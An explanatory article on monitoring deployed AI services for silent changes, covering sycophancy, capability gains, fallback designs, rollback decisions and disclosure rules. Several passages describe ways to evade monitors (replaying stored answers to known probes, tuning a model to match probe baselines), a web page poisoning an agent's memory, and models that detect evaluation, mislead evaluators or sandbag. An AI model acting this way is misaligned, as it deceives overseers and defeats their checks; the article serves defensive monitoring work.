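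The A/B test may even have favoured the more sycophantic model. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the A/B test also used their ratings. If users rated flattery highly during both training and testing, the training would have made the model more sycophantic and the test would have scored that as an improvement.

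OpenAI already knew that the model had changed and needed to know whether the new behaviour was acceptable, so probes that compare log probabilities would not have solved its problem. Outsiders knew less because OpenAI did not proactively announce the update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle, and wrote too little about the changes in its release notes. Customers could have used a probe to detect when the model changed, but not to find out that it had become more sycophantic.

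OpenAI has since said that it is adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. These should help catch the same problem again, but the next harmful change may affect a quality that nobody has thought to measure. Human reviewers who read a random sample of conversations and look for anything odd can notice a wider range of problems. If a fault appears in 5% of conversations and a reviewer recognises it half the time, reading about 120 conversations gives a 95% chance of flagging it at least once. At five minutes per conversation, that takes ten hours.

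Besides taking staff time, review requires the company to decide how many objections should stop a release, because reviewers disagree and sometimes object to harmless quirks. OpenAI has committed to blocking launches based on such judgements even when A/B tests look good, which will probably delay some harmless updates. Reading users' conversations also raises privacy concerns. OpenAI plans an additional test phase for users who choose to give direct feedback, which avoids some of these concerns, but volunteers may not notice the same problems as ordinary users.

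### When the state changes but the output doesn't

A system can also change internally while everything a monitor measures stays the same. For example, a thermometer in a duct that mixes air equally from two rooms will still read 20 degrees if one room warms from 20 to 30 while the other cools from 20 to 10.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the general condition for linear systems. Write y(x, a, t) for the measurements at time t when the system starts in state x and receives an unwanted input a. No monitor of those measurements can detect a if there are starting states x₁ and x₂ for which

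y(x₁, a, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

The measurements then match those of a healthy system that started in a different state. For a linear system, subtracting the healthy system's states from the changed system's leaves a movement of the state that keeps the output at zero. Engineers call such movements zero dynamics. As with the rank condition, no calculation on the existing measurements can detect the change.

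Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that adding a secret test signal can't expose an unwanted input that is already invisible in a linear system's output. The output is the sum of the response to the test signal and the response to everything else, so the unwanted input stays invisible during the test. The proof covers only unwanted inputs added to a linear system. Test signals can still reveal a changed coefficient, such as one caused by a dragging brake, and they can help with language models, which aren't linear.

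Engineers can address this by measuring something else, for example with a second thermometer in one of the rooms. For cars, *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024) recommends measuring both how fast the car is turning and its sideways acceleration, to prevent an attack that can keep one of these measurements unchanged. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) instead adds an auxiliary system with no zero dynamics. The attack changes this system's output even when the plant's output stays the same.

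An AI agent's memory can change without affecting the monitored signals. Suppose a malicious web page leads an agent to save a note that a supplier has a new bank account. The agent's answers stay the same until that supplier's next invoice arrives. Probes in a fresh conversation without stored memory would never reveal the note, but comparing the agent's memory with yesterday's copy would. The operator has to store those copies securely and sort suspicious notes from legitimate ones. The operator could also monitor the agent's tool calls, but that might raise an alarm only as the payment goes out.

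### Faults and adversaries

*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) points out that faults typically come from natural failures or wear, whereas an attacker designs false data to get past fault detectors. An adversary who knows the monitor can deliberately make changes it cannot detect, while a fault escapes detection only by chance.

The border inputs of Chauvin and colleagues show how large the difference can be. Suppose two tokens are tied for first place, and write d for the vector that describes how the gap between their scores responds to each weight. A small change h in the weights leaves the tie intact only if

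d · h = 0

A random change satisfies this equation with probability zero. But someone who controls the weights and knows all five border inputs in a monitor has only five such equations to satisfy. In a model with 8 billion weights, that leaves nearly 8 billion independent directions in which to change it. (The equations hold exactly only for very small changes, so a larger change would need further adjustment.)

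In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) classified attacks by what the adversary knows about the system, which data they can read and what they can alter. They also staged several attacks on a laboratory process with four water tanks. The last column of the table gives a comparable way to evade a monitor of an AI service.

| Attack | What the adversary needs | Why the monitor may stay quiet | AI counterpart |
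|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Access to sensor data, but no model of the system | It receives old, healthy readings | Returning stored answers to known probes |
| Bias injection | A limited model | The error stays below the alarm threshold | Making a change too small to trigger an alarm |
| Zero dynamics | A model of the plant and control of some inputs | The measured output doesn't respond | Adding a rule that no probe triggers |
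| Covert attack | Full knowledge and control of commands and readings | The false readings cancel the attack's effect | Adjusting a new model until its answers to known probes match the old ones |

Secret test signals work against replay because old recordings can't contain the response to a new signal, and fresh probes work against stored answers for the same reason. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that a provider could store the log probabilities for short, predictable prompts, but that storing them for every possible prompt would take too much memory.

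The model may respond differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a few studies, mostly in laboratory settings, in which models identified that they were being evaluated and misled the evaluators about their capabilities or training objectives.

Varied secret probes are the main defence against an adversary who studies the monitor, and they can be inexpensive. In the live trial by Chauvin and colleagues, setting up the border inputs and their baselines cost $0.0045 per endpoint. At that price, replacing the probes every day would cost about $1.64 a year, on top of the $0.52 they estimated for hourly checks. These endpoints were among the cheapest available, and probes disguised as normal work would cost more.

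Replacing probes also makes monitoring less sensitive, because a new probe can't reveal changes made before the customer recorded its baseline. The customer can avoid this by recording baselines for a large stock of probes at the start and keeping most of them in reserve. The provider will have seen a reserve probe only while the customer was recording its baseline, and the system's answers to it can still reveal any change since then.

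Keeping the probes secret also makes alarms harder to verify. A provider accused of changing its model will reasonably ask to see the probes and repeat the test. The customer can no longer rely on probes the provider has seen, so each disputed alarm leaves fewer secret probes for later tests.

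## Detecting a change in what a system can do

A deployed system can also gain abilities that its permissions and safeguards were not designed for. New abilities are harder to detect than lost ones, because a system can have an ability for months before anyone gives it a prompt that reveals it.

Behaviour is what a system does with a given input, and performance is how well that behaviour scores on a task. Capability is what the system could do with good elicitation, the effort people make to bring out its best performance. A model that refuses to write malicious code scores zero on a test of that skill, but it may still be able to write the code.

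Let S(e) be the system's score when testers use elicitation e, which covers the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. Then

performance = S(e₀)

capability = the highest S(e) for any e within a stated budget

where e₀ is the elicitation that the test or product normally uses. A residual measures changes in behaviour and performance directly, by comparing new answers or scores with a baseline. Observers can only infer capability, because nobody can try every e.

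A test score sets a lower limit on capability. If a score rises from 60% to 80%, the system is now capable of at least 80%, but the old system might also have reached 80% with a better prompt. If the score then falls to 40%, the system may still be capable of 80%.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. One task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The study seemed to confirm what many users already suspected, that GPT-4 was getting worse.

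A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. The critics ran the same test on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. They found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". The default answer had changed, and only "prime" was correct on the original test.

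Chen and colleagues later published a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, on which the score fell from 84% to 51%, as mentioned earlier. The June version still called nearly every number composite, so it scored about as well as a coin toss. The March score may not reflect real skill. Calling a number composite only if it ends in an even digit or a 5 would score equally well, because about 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range they sampled, end that way. That shortcut would have failed on the critics' test, which left out composites with factors below 30.

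| Way of answering | 500 primes | 500 random composites | Both sets together | Composites without small factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| "Composite" if the number ends in an even digit or 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | 67% | 84% | 0% |

Neither of the first two models in the table can recognise primes, but one scores 100% on the original test and the other 0%. The third matches the March version's score on the balanced test, possibly by coincidence. When Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers, they found mostly sound reasoning and seven correct conclusions, but also an answer that wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. The critics noted that the model often listed the possible divisors and then gave a result without doing the divisions.

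The most obvious change was in how the model responded to an instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the June version wrote 4. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version did not follow it and stayed at 51%. On a second task, counting the numbers in a short interval that have a certain arithmetical property, accuracy also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%, as the answers shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10.

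An alarm from a behaviour monitor would have been justified, and so would one from a performance monitor, at least for customers who used those prompts. Neither alarm would have shown that GPT-4 had lost a capability. To check whether it had, someone would have had to search for a prompt that made the June version reason again and then repeat the test. The critics acknowledged that customers whose product has stopped working would take little comfort in knowing that the model could still do the job if asked differently.

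An update can change what a model is capable of even if it leaves pre-training (the long first stage of training) alone. Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025 that many of the biggest gains of the previous year came from later stages, especially from rewarding models for correct solutions. The critics also argued that a capability loss was unlikely, because models acquire their capabilities in pre-training and later fine-tuning mostly brings them out or suppresses them. This rule was reasonable in 2023 but is now a poor guide.

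### Gains without new weights

A system can also gain capability while its weights stay the same, when people find better ways to use it. In the formula above, the set of available e grows, so the highest S(e) can rise even though no single S(e) has changed.

The easiest way to do this is to improve the prompt. The March version of GPT-4 scored 24 points higher when told to reason. In two 2026 experiments described earlier, adding a document about introspection to the prompt made one model much better at detecting injected concepts, and adding a fault-free run helped another diagnose faults.

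Tools can make up for an ability that the model lacks. Either version of GPT-4 could probably have scored close to 100% on the prime number questions if it had been able to run a few lines of code.

More computation per answer can mean longer reasoning or more attempts. Take a model that solves 12% of a set of hacking exercises at the first attempt. The exercises show whether an attempt has succeeded, so the model can simply try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

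1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%

But if the model always solves the same 12% of the exercises and never the others, 20 attempts still give 12%. The first-attempt score is the same in both cases, so testers need the extra attempts to tell which one applies.

Memory and teams of agents help most on long tasks. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time gets through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. If a second agent catches and corrects half of the errors, the figure rises to 61%. Stored notes can similarly prevent mistakes the agent would make after losing track of earlier work.

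The best-known measurements of progress mix these gains with the effects of new weights. Bengio and colleagues reported that within a year, the length of software and reasoning tasks that leading systems completed half the time rose from 18 minutes to over two hours, measured by how long the tasks take a person. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best scores rose from under 5% for models released in early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. These figures compare newer models with older ones, so they don't show how much an older model would have gained from newer tools alone.

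An assessment of capability can also change because testers learn more. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which the company requires its strictest safeguards. On 1 September, after more evidence and evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The announcement describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so a test without those tools could have rated it lower.

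### Why monitors built for losses miss gains

Many monitors raise an alarm only when a score falls. The CUSUM described earlier, tuned to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 60%, loses an average of 0.23 points per question while the service is healthy. If the pass rate rises to 97%, the CUSUM loses an average of 0.35 points per question, so an alarm becomes even less likely.

In the 2023 study, for example, GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A monitor that looked only for losses would have missed this rise. Part of the rise probably came from a change in how the model presented its answers. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" first and reason afterwards, so its official answer could be wrong even when its reasoning reached the right conclusion. The June version reasoned first. The system had become more useful,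 though some of the ability was already there in March.

A test that is too easy also hides gains. Once a system passes nearly every question, its score can barely rise, which is called a ceiling effect. The table applies the earlier delay formula to a gain that triples the odds of passing each question, with one false alarm per 100,000 questions.

| Pass rate before the gain | Pass rate after it | Questions needed to detect the gain |
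|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.7% | 3,800 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 390 |
| 50% | 75% | 90 |
| 10% | 25% | 120 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 920 |

A monitor detects gains fastest when the system initially passes about half the questions. If the system already passes every question, the monitor cannot detect a gain, however many questions it asks. Very hard tests can also miss gains, because a system that fails every question can improve a good deal before it passes one. Operators who monitor for losses naturally choose tasks that the healthy system nearly always completes, because failures then stand out, but these tasks are the worst for detecting gains.

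Other gains are in abilities that the baseline doesn't measure. A company that monitors a customer service agent will probably test whether it handles refunds correctly, but has no reason to test whether it can find security flaws in the company's software. If an update gives the agent that ability, its refund scores may not change.

Gains from third-party tools are the hardest to detect. Suppose an outside programmer publishes software that lets a hosted model make 20 attempts at each hacking exercise. The provider has changed nothing, so the distribution of answers to every probe of the service stays the same. The sensitive API tests described earlier would correctly show no change, even though people can now do much more with the model.

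### Designing tests for gains

A monitor can look for gains as well as losses by running a second CUSUM in the opposite direction, or by using the generalised likelihood ratio test, which covers both. A rise in scores may come from easier questions, or from test questions that have leaked into the training data, so the operator should repeat the test with new questions before concluding that capability has increased.

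The tests also need tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement. A practical set would include some tasks the system nearly always passes, which reveal losses, as well as some it passes about half the time and some it has never passed, which reveal gains. Where possible, the difficult tasks should test abilities that would require new safeguards, even if the product isn't meant to use them. As systems improve, the operator has to keep adding harder tasks and retain enough of the old ones to compare scores over time.

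Neither measure detects gains from better elicitation if the monitor keeps using last year's prompts and tools. Testers therefore need to repeat the elicitation from time to time, using the best current methods. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a thorough approach in which testers use the most capable settings, the best available software around the model, and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, as outsiders could. Even then, the company treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

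Updating the tools creates a new ambiguity, since a higher score may come from the tools or from the model. Running an archived model separates the two, as in the hospital example. Suppose last year's model solved 20% of a set of tasks with last year's tools, and today's model solves 50% with today's tools. If last year's model solves 45% with today's tools, then

50 − 20 = (50 − 45) + (45 − 20)

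Better tools account for 25 points of the gain and the new model for only 5. Any older model still in service has gained those 25 points too, even though nobody has updated it. A customer can make this comparison only while the provider keeps the old version available.

Frequent testing can make elicitation worse. Anthropic (2026) lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, poorer elicitation. In the version history of its safety policy, it also acknowledged that by 2024 some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as making several attempts and choosing the best, or asking the model to reason first, but it judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low.

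A longer interval between tests requires a wider safety margin. If the length of tasks that systems can complete grows from 18 minutes to two hours in a year, it grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.6-fold in six. A model with fixed weights will usually gain more slowly, so these factors are a cautious starting point for the margin. Margins are hard to set, however. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, and the company conceded that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence.

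A further difficulty is that models may sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests. If one does, OpenAI plans to find a test that overcomes the sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. Assuming a limit avoids relying on the misleading score, but it may lead the company to restrict a model that is less capable than it fears.

### When developers repeat capability tests

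Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of the models already analysed. The rule for internal models covers risks from automated research and from misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets.

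Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a regular schedule, which gives it an occasion to reconsider old models even if it has changed nothing. Each report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to repeat an old model's evaluations with current tools. A report could therefore rely on results from when the model was released.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in version 2 of April 2025, relies on events. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company has not yet addressed. Besides new frontier models and much more capable agents, its examples include "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. They also include "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".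 (A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one.)

The example of deployment conditions is valuable because it covers new features on old weights. The example of unexpected increases is harder to apply, since the company needs some evidence of an increase before it knows that it must run the full tests. For gains made elsewhere, OpenAI commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and to "reassess our evaluations as needed". Only this part of the framework directly addresses such gains, and it sets no deadline or threshold.

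OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if "the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update", if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI may also run lighter tests after an update, or when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

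The first exemption is partly circular because it depends on whether capabilities have changed, which is what a new test would establish. A company that skips the test has to rely on old results or on news from outside. The six-month decision also applies only to the most capable models, so an older model could be excluded even while newer tools continue to extend what people can do with it.

| Trigger | Gain from a new model | Gain from a feature the developer adds | Gain from outsiders' tools |
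|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report every 3–6 months | Yes | Yes, if the evaluations include the feature | Only if Anthropic repeats the tests with those tools |
| Anthropic: analysis between reports | Yes, if large | Not clearly | No, if the model itself is unchanged |
| OpenAI: new or changed deployment | Yes | Yes, if significant | Only through reassessment "as needed" |
| OpenAI: six-monthly decision | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI recognises a material change | Only if OpenAI learns of the gain some other way |

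These rules may soon change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any further frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides safeguards among research, internal use and public release. A model can gain capabilities from outside tools long after its public release, so a revised framework would still need a rule for retesting models already in service.

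*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes more definite triggers. A change would require full re-evaluation if it shifted benchmark scores by more than a set threshold, significantly altered refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or introduced a dangerous capability. A smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Providers would also have to disclose any change to components such as the system prompt, tools or the computation used per answer within a fixed period. These triggers would be much less vague than words such as "material", but the proposed thresholds are only illustrative, and providers could tune their systems to the reference tests.

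But all three triggers respond only to changes the provider makes, so they too would miss a gain from an outsider's software. A developer could add a rule to retest when a new public tool substantially raises any model's score on tasks related to a dangerous capability. Someone would have to follow a large number of tools, most of which make little difference, and decide which ones justify an expensive test. This effort matters most before a model's weights are released, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

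Independent researchers could do some of this work, but providers' terms of service may discourage them. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, six restricted benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad rules against competing uses. None let outsiders confirm that they were using the version covered by the published safety evaluation. A researcher who gets a much higher score than the developer reported therefore cannot be sure whether better elicitation brought out an existing capability or the provider silently changed the model.

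## What should follow an alarm

Recovery, the third task of fault detection, returns a system to an acceptable condition. Engineers usually have only a few ways to do this. The satellite software in *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) can restart a subsystem, switch to its backup, or put the whole satellite into safe mode. If a control unit has a minor error, the software may restart it. After a severe error, the software switches the unit off and activates its backup. If the backup also malfunctions, the satellite goes into safe mode, which gives operators on the ground as much time as possible to fix the problem.

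In a draft handbook on fault management, NASA (2012) calls this last step "safing" and defines it as giving up some goals to preserve the spacecraft. Designers should show that safe mode works whatever the cause, even in situations that no known fault could produce, and that the original fault can't disable it.

The operator of an AI service has similar options. It can switch to an earlier version or another provider's model. It can reduce the system's authority, for example by letting an agent draft payments but not send them. It can also reconfigure the service, perhaps by routing traffic around a suspect group of servers, but only if it knows which part is at fault. Otherwise, the response has to be broader and more disruptive. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) reports that when a satellite's software can't identify the failed unit, it reconfigures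 everything, and the satellite is often out of service for several hours to several days.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha proposed a way to safely use a complex component that nobody can verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but too complex to verify and one slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A simple check then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

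A controller's commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. It is easier to check whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the system stable after the command, so the Simplex architecture carries out commands that pass this test and rejects the rest.

Suppose a complex program drives a car, and a simple one can only brake, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second, the simple program needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor must hand control to the simple program before the clear road ahead shrinks to 40 metres plus an allowance for the distance the car covers between checks. The handover doesn't depend on whether a silent change, a disturbance or a poor design brought the car so close to an obstacle, so the architecture is useful even against changes that don't show up in a residual.

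The Boeing 777 works on the same principle. Its normal controller is sophisticated and specific to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the secondary one can handle. Engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new controllers and for updating control systems while they run, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

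Sha's guarantee requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, that the simple part acts in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers have considered. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the architecture to systems that contain large AI models, and separates what a model can do from what it is allowed to do. Switching transfers control to the simple part, while shielding blocks or modifies a single action and leaves the model in control.

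An AI service has an equivalent if a simple check can recognise unacceptable actions and a simple fallback can take over. For an agent that handles refunds, a short program can allow refunds only to the card used for the purchase, and only up to the purchase price, and send all other cases to staff. These limits hold no matter how the model changes. But they don't stop the agent from misleading a customer about the returns policy, since no short program can check an open-ended answer. The staff also have to keep up. If they can handle 2,000 cases a day and a fault sends them 20,000, the fallback fails Sha's second condition.

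The previous version of a model is a much weaker backup than a simple controller, because it is as complex as the new version and may run on the same faulty servers. Sha counted the 747's control laws as simple because engineers understood them well after decades of use, but few AI models stay in service that long.

How well an operator can limit the damage after an alarm depends on whether the agent's actions can be undone. The operator can reverse an edit to a file under version control, but not the deletion of a database's only copy. Requiring approval for irreversible actions therefore gives the operator more time to respond to an alarm.

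The operator also needs a rule for restoring the system's authority. In the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to switch back and to retrain the neural controller while the system runs.

### Rolling back or waiting for more data

Suppose a company releases an update, and a monitor raises a weak alarm the next day. In the company's experience, one update in 20 has a serious fault. The monitor raises an alarm within a day for 80% of faulty updates, but also for 10% of sound ones. The probability that this update is faulty is

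(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

Rolling back costs $6,000 in staff time and lost improvements. A faulty update does $500 of harm an hour, and one more day of testing would show whether the update is faulty. If the company waits and the fault is real, the day's harm is $12,000 and rolling back brings the total to $18,000. A third option is to return half the users to the old version for the day, which costs $1,000 and halves the harm.

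| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if the fault is real | Expected cost at 30% | Expected cost at 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back now | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Wait a day | $0 | $18,000 | $5,300 | $13,900 |
| Return half the users for a day | $1,000 | $13,000 | $4,600 | $10,300 |

After one alarm, the cheapest response is to return half the users to the previous version. This also lets the company compare both versions on the same day's requests, which rules out a change in the inputs as the cause of any difference. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability of a fault rises to 77%, and the company should roll back all users at once.

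With R for the cost of rolling back and H for the harm done while waiting, rolling back is cheaper than waiting if the probability of a fault is above

R / (R + H)

Here the threshold is one in three. If a faulty agent could make $200,000 of irreversible payments in a day, the threshold would fall to about 3%. The chance of a fault is above that even before any alarm, at 5%, so the company should finish testing the new version before letting it make such payments.

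Waiting for more data after an alarm makes sense only if the data can be collected before the damage occurs. NASA's handbook defines the time to criticality as the time a failure takes to irrevocably compromise an objective. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 87% takes about 25 days at 100 questions a day. After an alarm, the company could pay to send all 2,500 questions in an afternoon.

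Rolling back also requires a complete earlier system to return to. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that operators of AI systems often can't restore a combination of parts known to work, because no tool tracks which versions belong together. For example, restoring an old embedding model without its old search index would create the mismatch described in the first section. An operator should save the weights, prompts, index and settings as one set, and test restoring it.

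### Staged releases and soak periods

In a staged release, the developer first gives an update to a small share of users. During a soak period, the developer holds the update at one stage and watches for problems before releasing it to more users.

Releasing an update in stages reduces harm much more when evidence of a fault comes late than when the developer can score results immediately. Suppose a service handles 10,000 tasks a day, and an update lowers the success rate from 90% to 87%. If every task is scored immediately, a full release produces the 2,500 results needed for detection in six hours, while a release to 1% of users takes 25 days. About 2,500 tasks go through the faulty version either way. If the developer instead relies on complaints, and the first useful ones take a week to arrive, a full release exposes 70,000 tasks and a 1% release exposes 700, although the smaller group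 will also produce fewer complaints.

After tracing the decline in Claude Code to three product changes in April 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods, gradual rollouts and a broader set of evaluations "for any change that could trade off against intelligence". It will also run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure their effects. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

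Broader evaluations would probably have caught the length limits, since one later showed the 3% drop, but several more weeks of the original tests probably would not have. The promise may not cover changes like the one that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, because engineers regarded that change as an efficiency improvement and might not have classed it as a possible tradeoff against intelligence. Anthropic also hasn't specified a minimum soak period or the size of a rollout's first stage.

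### Changes that users discovered first

In 2025, users of the social network X exposed several changes to the chatbot Grok through its answers. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that in February users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. Its answer included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An engineer at xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. Grok's answer could reveal this change because the instruction was part of its input, which a change to its weights would not have been.

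At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up unfounded claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. xAI explained the change nearly two days later, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). By then, the computer scientist Jen Golbeck had inferred from the similar answers that Grok had been given a fixed instruction. xAI said the change had bypassed its code review, and promised to publish Grok's prompts and add checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

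In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to other code that had reactivated old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Publishing the prompts had not exposed the problem in advance. Willison found that a sentence xAI blamed for the behaviour did not appear in the published history, and recommended that xAI automatically publish each prompt when it is deployed.

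These changes were easy to notice because the answers were so strange. An instruction that slightly favoured one side in political answers could have lasted much longer.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, measures what providers disclose after release. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. The nine providers it covers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

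| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keep a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Document a version name that customers can fix in place | 5 of 9 |
| Publish which dated version each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Let outsiders link a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a new model. For example, "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while DeepSeek's release notes recorded ten versions served under it. Changelogs covered launches and prices better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Only three or four providers documented those changes (the paper gives both figures).

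The last row of the table matters most for safety. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the company's API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which of them OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the model it served, by naming a fixed version in its evaluations. But outsiders still couldn't confirm that the API served that version with the system prompt and filters used in the evaluations.

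One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so the reliability of the scoring is unknown. Each total also combines very different things, so Cohere could come second with 22 points even though its terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. The scorecard covers only public disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a provider tests its updates poorly.

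Abraham and Bucknall's three proposed triggers, described in the previous section, respond to changes in capability, drift in behaviour and changes to components. The component trigger, which lists system prompts, would have covered Grok's altered prompt and Claude Code's length limits. It may not have covered the deletion of Claude's reasoning, because the list doesn't include how a harness handles a conversation's history. A provider also can't disclose a fault it doesn't know about, such as Anthropic's compiler fault in 2025. The drift trigger could catch such faults, but only if the test prompts are sensitive to them. To stop providers from tuning their systems to those prompts, Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving private ones to qualified outsiders.

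### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models. The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after release. The system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which means a change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and included in the initial assessment don't count.

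The high-risk rules don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Providers of general-purpose models must already keep their technical documentation up to date for regulators and for companies that build on the models. The European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that the law seldom ties terms such as "substantial modification" to measurable thresholds. The Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly applies to further training and would not cover most changes to prompts, filters or routing.

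US rules for medical devices deal with updates more directly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a hospital warning model each year as long as each new version catches at least 80% of deteriorating patients in a fixed test.

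Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues note in *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft. In the EU, the Medical Devices Regulation already requires monitoring after sale.

| Rules | How they treat changes | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment after a substantial modification; monitoring after release | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
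| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation kept up to date | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
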